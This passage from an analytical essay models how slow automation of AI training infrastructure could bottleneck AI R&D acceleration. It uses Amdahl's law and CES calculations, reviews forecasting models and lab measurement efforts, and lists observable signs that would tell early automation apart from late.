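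Take a project of 50 weeks, with infrastructure at an assumed 20% of the critical path.

| | Other work | Infrastructure | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 weeks | 10 weeks | 50 weeks | 1× |
| Other work 10 times faster, infrastructure unchanged | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 14 weeks | 3.6× |
| Other work 10 times faster, infrastructure twice as fast | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 5.6× |
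| Only infrastructure 10 times faster | 40 weeks | 1 week | 41 weeks | 1.2× |

The same skill at infrastructure work saves a much larger share of the project's time once the other work has become fast. Doubling the speed of infrastructure work today would cut the project from 50 weeks to 45. If everything else were already ten times faster, it would cut the project from 14 weeks to 9.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 20% share. If infrastructure were 5% of the path and stayed at human speed, the project would go 6.9 times faster, and at 40% it would go 2.2 times faster. Hours worked are a poor guide to the real share, because tuning a kernel while researchers are still testing ideas delays nobody, whereas an unexplained crash on the flagship run delays everyone waiting for that model.

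Faults during the run probably account for little of a project's length. At 90% goodput, a run as long as Meta's 54 days loses about five days, or 1.5% of a 50-week project. For delays to reach 20% of the project, most of them would have to come from preparing the run and bringing up new hardware. Microsoft's bring-up took about five months, but a lab that continues its research on older chips in the meantime may lose much less.

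The table also leaves out the time the chips spend computing. If the training run took eight of the 50 weeks and stayed that long, doing all the other work ten times faster, including infrastructure, would make the whole project only 4.1 times faster. Agents that think faster would not shorten the run, though faster chips, more chips, or higher MFU would.

A lab would also respond to the bottleneck. Infrastructure takes up 71% of the time in the 14-week project, so managers would have good reason to move people and agents to it. Anthropic describes a smaller case, in which human code review became the bottleneck when Claude began to write most of the company's code. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat website.

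Research could speed up considerably (3.6 times in the table) even if humans still did all the infrastructure work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking this kind of acceleration before full automation. A forecaster who assumes that research will speed up only once every task is automated may therefore expect the speed-up too late.

### Can other work make up for slow infrastructure?

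Amdahl's law assumes that a lab must do a fixed amount of each kind of work. Economists use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which lets one input partly replace another. With the same shares as before, it is

total speed = (0.8 × s^r + 0.2 × i^r)^(1/r)

Here *s* is the speed of the other work, *i* is the speed of infrastructure, and *r* is an exponent that sets how easily either can replace the other. If *r* is −1, the formula becomes 1 / (0.8/s + 0.2/i), which is Amdahl's law. As *r* approaches 0, it becomes s^0.8 × i^0.2, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. If *r* is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and the total is a weighted average.

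| Exponent *r* | Other work 10×, infrastructure unchanged | Other work 10×, infrastructure 2× | Only infrastructure 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.2× | 4.2× | 1.1× |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 3.6× | 5.6× | 1.2× |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 6.3× | 7.2× | 1.6× |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 8.2× | 8.4× | 2.8× |

Two forecasters can therefore agree that infrastructure will be automated last and still disagree about whether that matters. Slow infrastructure reduces a tenfold speed-up to 2.2 times with an exponent of −2, but only to 6.3 times with Cobb-Douglas.

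Amdahl's law probably holds approximately during a single training run, because good research ideas, however many there are, won't restart a flagship run that has stopped.

Over several years, a lab has more ways to get around the problem. It can choose model designs that are easy to run, as Reflection did when it changed its model's dimensions to suit a better-supported kernel. It can also keep more spare machines, or wait to use a new chip until other companies have found its faults. Each of these costs money or reduces efficiency, but a lab with ten times as many good ideas could accept some waste. The exponent should therefore probably be higher in forecasts that cover longer periods.

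### What forecasting models do with this work

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, three inputs improve algorithms: human labour, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Infrastructure engineers are part of human labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish separate staff numbers for researchers and engineers, so that a model could treat the two as different inputs.

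They mainly ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. They also assume that in the long run, algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to research effort. Under these assumptions, progress can keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%, because a gain of 6.5 points then leads to enough new research to add roughly another 6.5. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents launched, which is below that threshold, though they think the figure has been rising.

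On these numbers, a one-off efficiency gain that multiplies computation by 1.62 adds about 3.1 points. At 9% a point, each point eventually leads to about 0.6 more through better algorithms, those lead to further points, and the total approaches 7.5. The ceiling on MFU and goodput therefore limits the direct gain but not what the lab does with it. However, buying 62% more chips for training would have the same effect, so automating infrastructure has no special advantage here.

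Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens if AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten. Overall efficiency rises to about 1.8 times its previous level, and further improvements to that process can't raise it past double unless the other process improves too. They call this pattern a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, which fits the view that kernel engineering and other work with a clear score will be automated early.

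Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as compute-centric, was an early formal model of how AI progress might accelerate. In 2026, Davidson and colleagues published a general theory in which several technologies feed into one another. A forecaster could use that theory to treat infrastructure as a separate technology, but would still have to find estimates of how much AI improves it and how much it contributes to the others.

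Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used changes in the relative prices of research labour and compute for experiments to try to measure how easily one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Infrastructure work doesn't fit neatly into this two-input model, because the engineers count as labour but produce more usable compute. A lab that automates their work therefore gains both labour and compute.

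Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a formula simple enough to show this. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, asks how much faster employees would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. Its low-confidence guess for Anthropic with Mythos Preview was 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. It then estimates

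overall AI progress = 2/3 × (labour speed^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45) + 1/3

The last third is progress from larger training runs, which the formula holds at its normal rate. A labour speed of 1.55 makes overall progress 1.18 times as fast. If all work sped up as much as research engineering, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast. Engineering's lead therefore hardly affects overall progress at this stage.

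The answer matters much more once agents do most of the work ten times faster. The labour speeds here come from Amdahl's law, again with infrastructure at 20%, and compute for experiments stays fixed.

| | Labour speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| All work 10 times faster | 10× | 2.7× |
| Infrastructure unchanged, the rest 10 times faster | 3.6× | 1.7× |
| Infrastructure twice as fast, the rest 10 times faster | 5.6× | 2.0× |
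| Only infrastructure 10 times faster | 1.2× | 1.1× |

Redwood mentions that Anthropic treats a doubling of the overall pace of progress as a dramatic acceleration. On these assumptions, whether the lab doubles its pace depends on whether infrastructure work speeds up. But the labour exponent matters as much, and Redwood also considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.3, progress would be 1.7 times as fast if all work sped up and 1.3 times as fast if infrastructure work didn't. With 0.7, it would be 3.7 times as fast in the first case and 2.0 times in the second.

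Early automation would also increase the compute term. If experiments ran at 60% MFU instead of 40%, they would have 1.5 times as much usable compute, and overall progress would be about 13% faster. In the same formula, making only infrastructure work ten times faster saves enough labour to add about 8%. Better kernels could therefore speed up research more than the engineers' saved time would.

Redwood says its formula simplifies a more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses somewhat different constants. Redwood estimates that labour would have to become about 5.3 times as fast to double AI progress, and understands that the AI Futures model requires about 8 times.

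*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* takes a labour speed-up of about 1.6 times from Redwood. It estimates that overall progress is running at about 1.2 times its normal rate, and that takeoff is about two more years away in the default AI Futures model. If that model treats infrastructure as ordinary labour, as Redwood's version does, the two-year forecast assumes that infrastructure keeps up with the rest. A forecaster who expects it to lag should add time, but how much depends on the share and the exponent.

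### What the measurements can show

Forecasters would need data on infrastructure by itself to settle this, but the usual categories don't isolate it. Anthropic counts both setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, counts watching experiments, fixing bugs and finding efficiency gains as research engineering, but places managing hardware outside the core of AI R&D, alongside hiring and office space. Under that division, a lab could automate all of its core R&D and still have people looking after the cluster. Forecasters may also learn little about cluster operations from Redwood's figure of 1.75 times for research engineering.

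Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is more useful here. The research organisation Epoch AI modelled it on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs down into tasks. It lists more than sixty tasks at a leading AI lab in six categories, which Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run has three parts:

- *monitoring runs*, which means watching training and evaluation jobs, catching problems and restoring a healthy run
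- *hardware infrastructure operations*, which means keeping large clusters healthy, well used and quick to recover
- *inference reliability engineering*, which means keeping the systems that serve finished models stable and fast

In Epoch's task list, most of large-run infrastructure engineering falls under monitoring runs and hardware operations, though writing a new kernel might fit better under Build. Epoch split a task whenever AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Forecasters need that separation to compare the early and late views.

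Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch says the ratings are quite subjective.

An average of such ratings could hide a bottleneck. If 54 of 60 tasks reach level 5 and six infrastructure tasks stay at level 2, the average is 4.7 and 90% of the tasks are fully automated. But if those six tasks take up 20% of the critical path, they could still limit the lab to well under five times its former speed.

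Anthropic has turned Epoch's scale into a company-wide measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the R&D Automation Index draws on Slack messages and other internal records. Claude led 26% of the work (level 4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

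The 26% is a single share for all of the company's AI R&D, so it can't show whether infrastructure is ahead or behind. If infrastructure were 20% of the work, Claude could be leading all of it and 7.5% of everything else, or none of it and 32.5% of everything else. Both give 26%, but they suggest opposite answers about which work agents take over first.

The index also measures how much Claude does, not how much faster the company works. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal data. The evaluators could ask for separate figures for run monitoring and hardware operations, and for how long jobs wait for a person.

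Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI could assist with monitoring and troubleshooting training runs, but that data on how well it does so are limited. They propose that labs track several metrics that would help, including how many researchers they employ, how those researchers divide their time, which actions AI systems have permission to take, and how labs use AI in high-stakes decisions.

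Permission lists would be especially informative about flagship runs, because a change in the list would show directly that an agent may now restart or reconfigure a run without asking. A drop in the time engineers spend on a cluster could instead be the result of better scripts.

### What each view predicts

Over the next few years, the two views predict different things that a lab, or an outsider with access to one, could check.

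| What to watch | If automation comes early | If automation comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to act on the flagship run | Agents act alone while people still choose the experiments | Agents choose and run experiments while people still approve changes to the flagship run |
| Time from new chips to the first large run | Falls sharply, perhaps to a few weeks | Stays at many months |
| Engineers per 10,000 accelerators | Falls faster than researchers per experiment | Falls more slowly |
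| Epoch's ratings | Monitoring and hardware tasks reach level 5 before Decide and Design | Monitoring and hardware tasks are among the last to reach level 5 |
| What holds up the next model | A lack of good ideas or of compute | Finished plans waiting for a working cluster |

The most direct test of the critical path is to see what delays the next model. In the 50-week example, people's work on other tasks would at first take 40 weeks and infrastructure 10. If the late view is right and other work becomes ten times faster, infrastructure should account for most of the delay in a lab's project records. If the early view is right, infrastructure's share should shrink first, while projects become only slightly faster.

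Headcounts are harder to interpret. A lab might hire more cluster engineers because it is building five new data centres, even if each engineer looks after many more chips than before, so the table counts engineers per 10,000 accelerators. Even that figure could fall without any help from agents, because hardware has become more reliable or scripts have improved.

MFU and goodput also don't show whether agents caused an improvement. Goodput could rise from 90% to 97% because of faster restarts, as it did at some labs before agents played any part. To credit agents, a lab would need to know who or what found each improvement. It could also run the same recipe on similar clusters with and without an agent, but few labs would use a flagship run for that.

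Labs can also be slow to give agents permission to do work they are already able to do. A lab could check for this by having the agent write down what it would do in each incident before engineers act, then comparing its proposals with what the engineers did. If the proposals were good but the agent had no authority to carry them out, that would support the late view's timing, but not its claim that the work is too hard for agents.

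Since agents may take over the five jobs at different times, a forecaster should use a separate speed for each job instead of treating infrastructure as either automated or not.

New data might not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that experts who disagree about how fast automation will proceed also make different assumptions about how AI R&D works, so they may interpret the same evidence differently. If a lab trains models faster while its cluster team stays the same size, one forecaster could conclude that infrastructure was never a bottleneck, and another that agents have removed it.

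Outsiders may also see little of the evidence. Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which could easily include detailed figures on training speed and failures. The easiest sign for outsiders to follow may be the number of months between a new chip's first deliveries and the first leading model that a lab says it trained on that chip.
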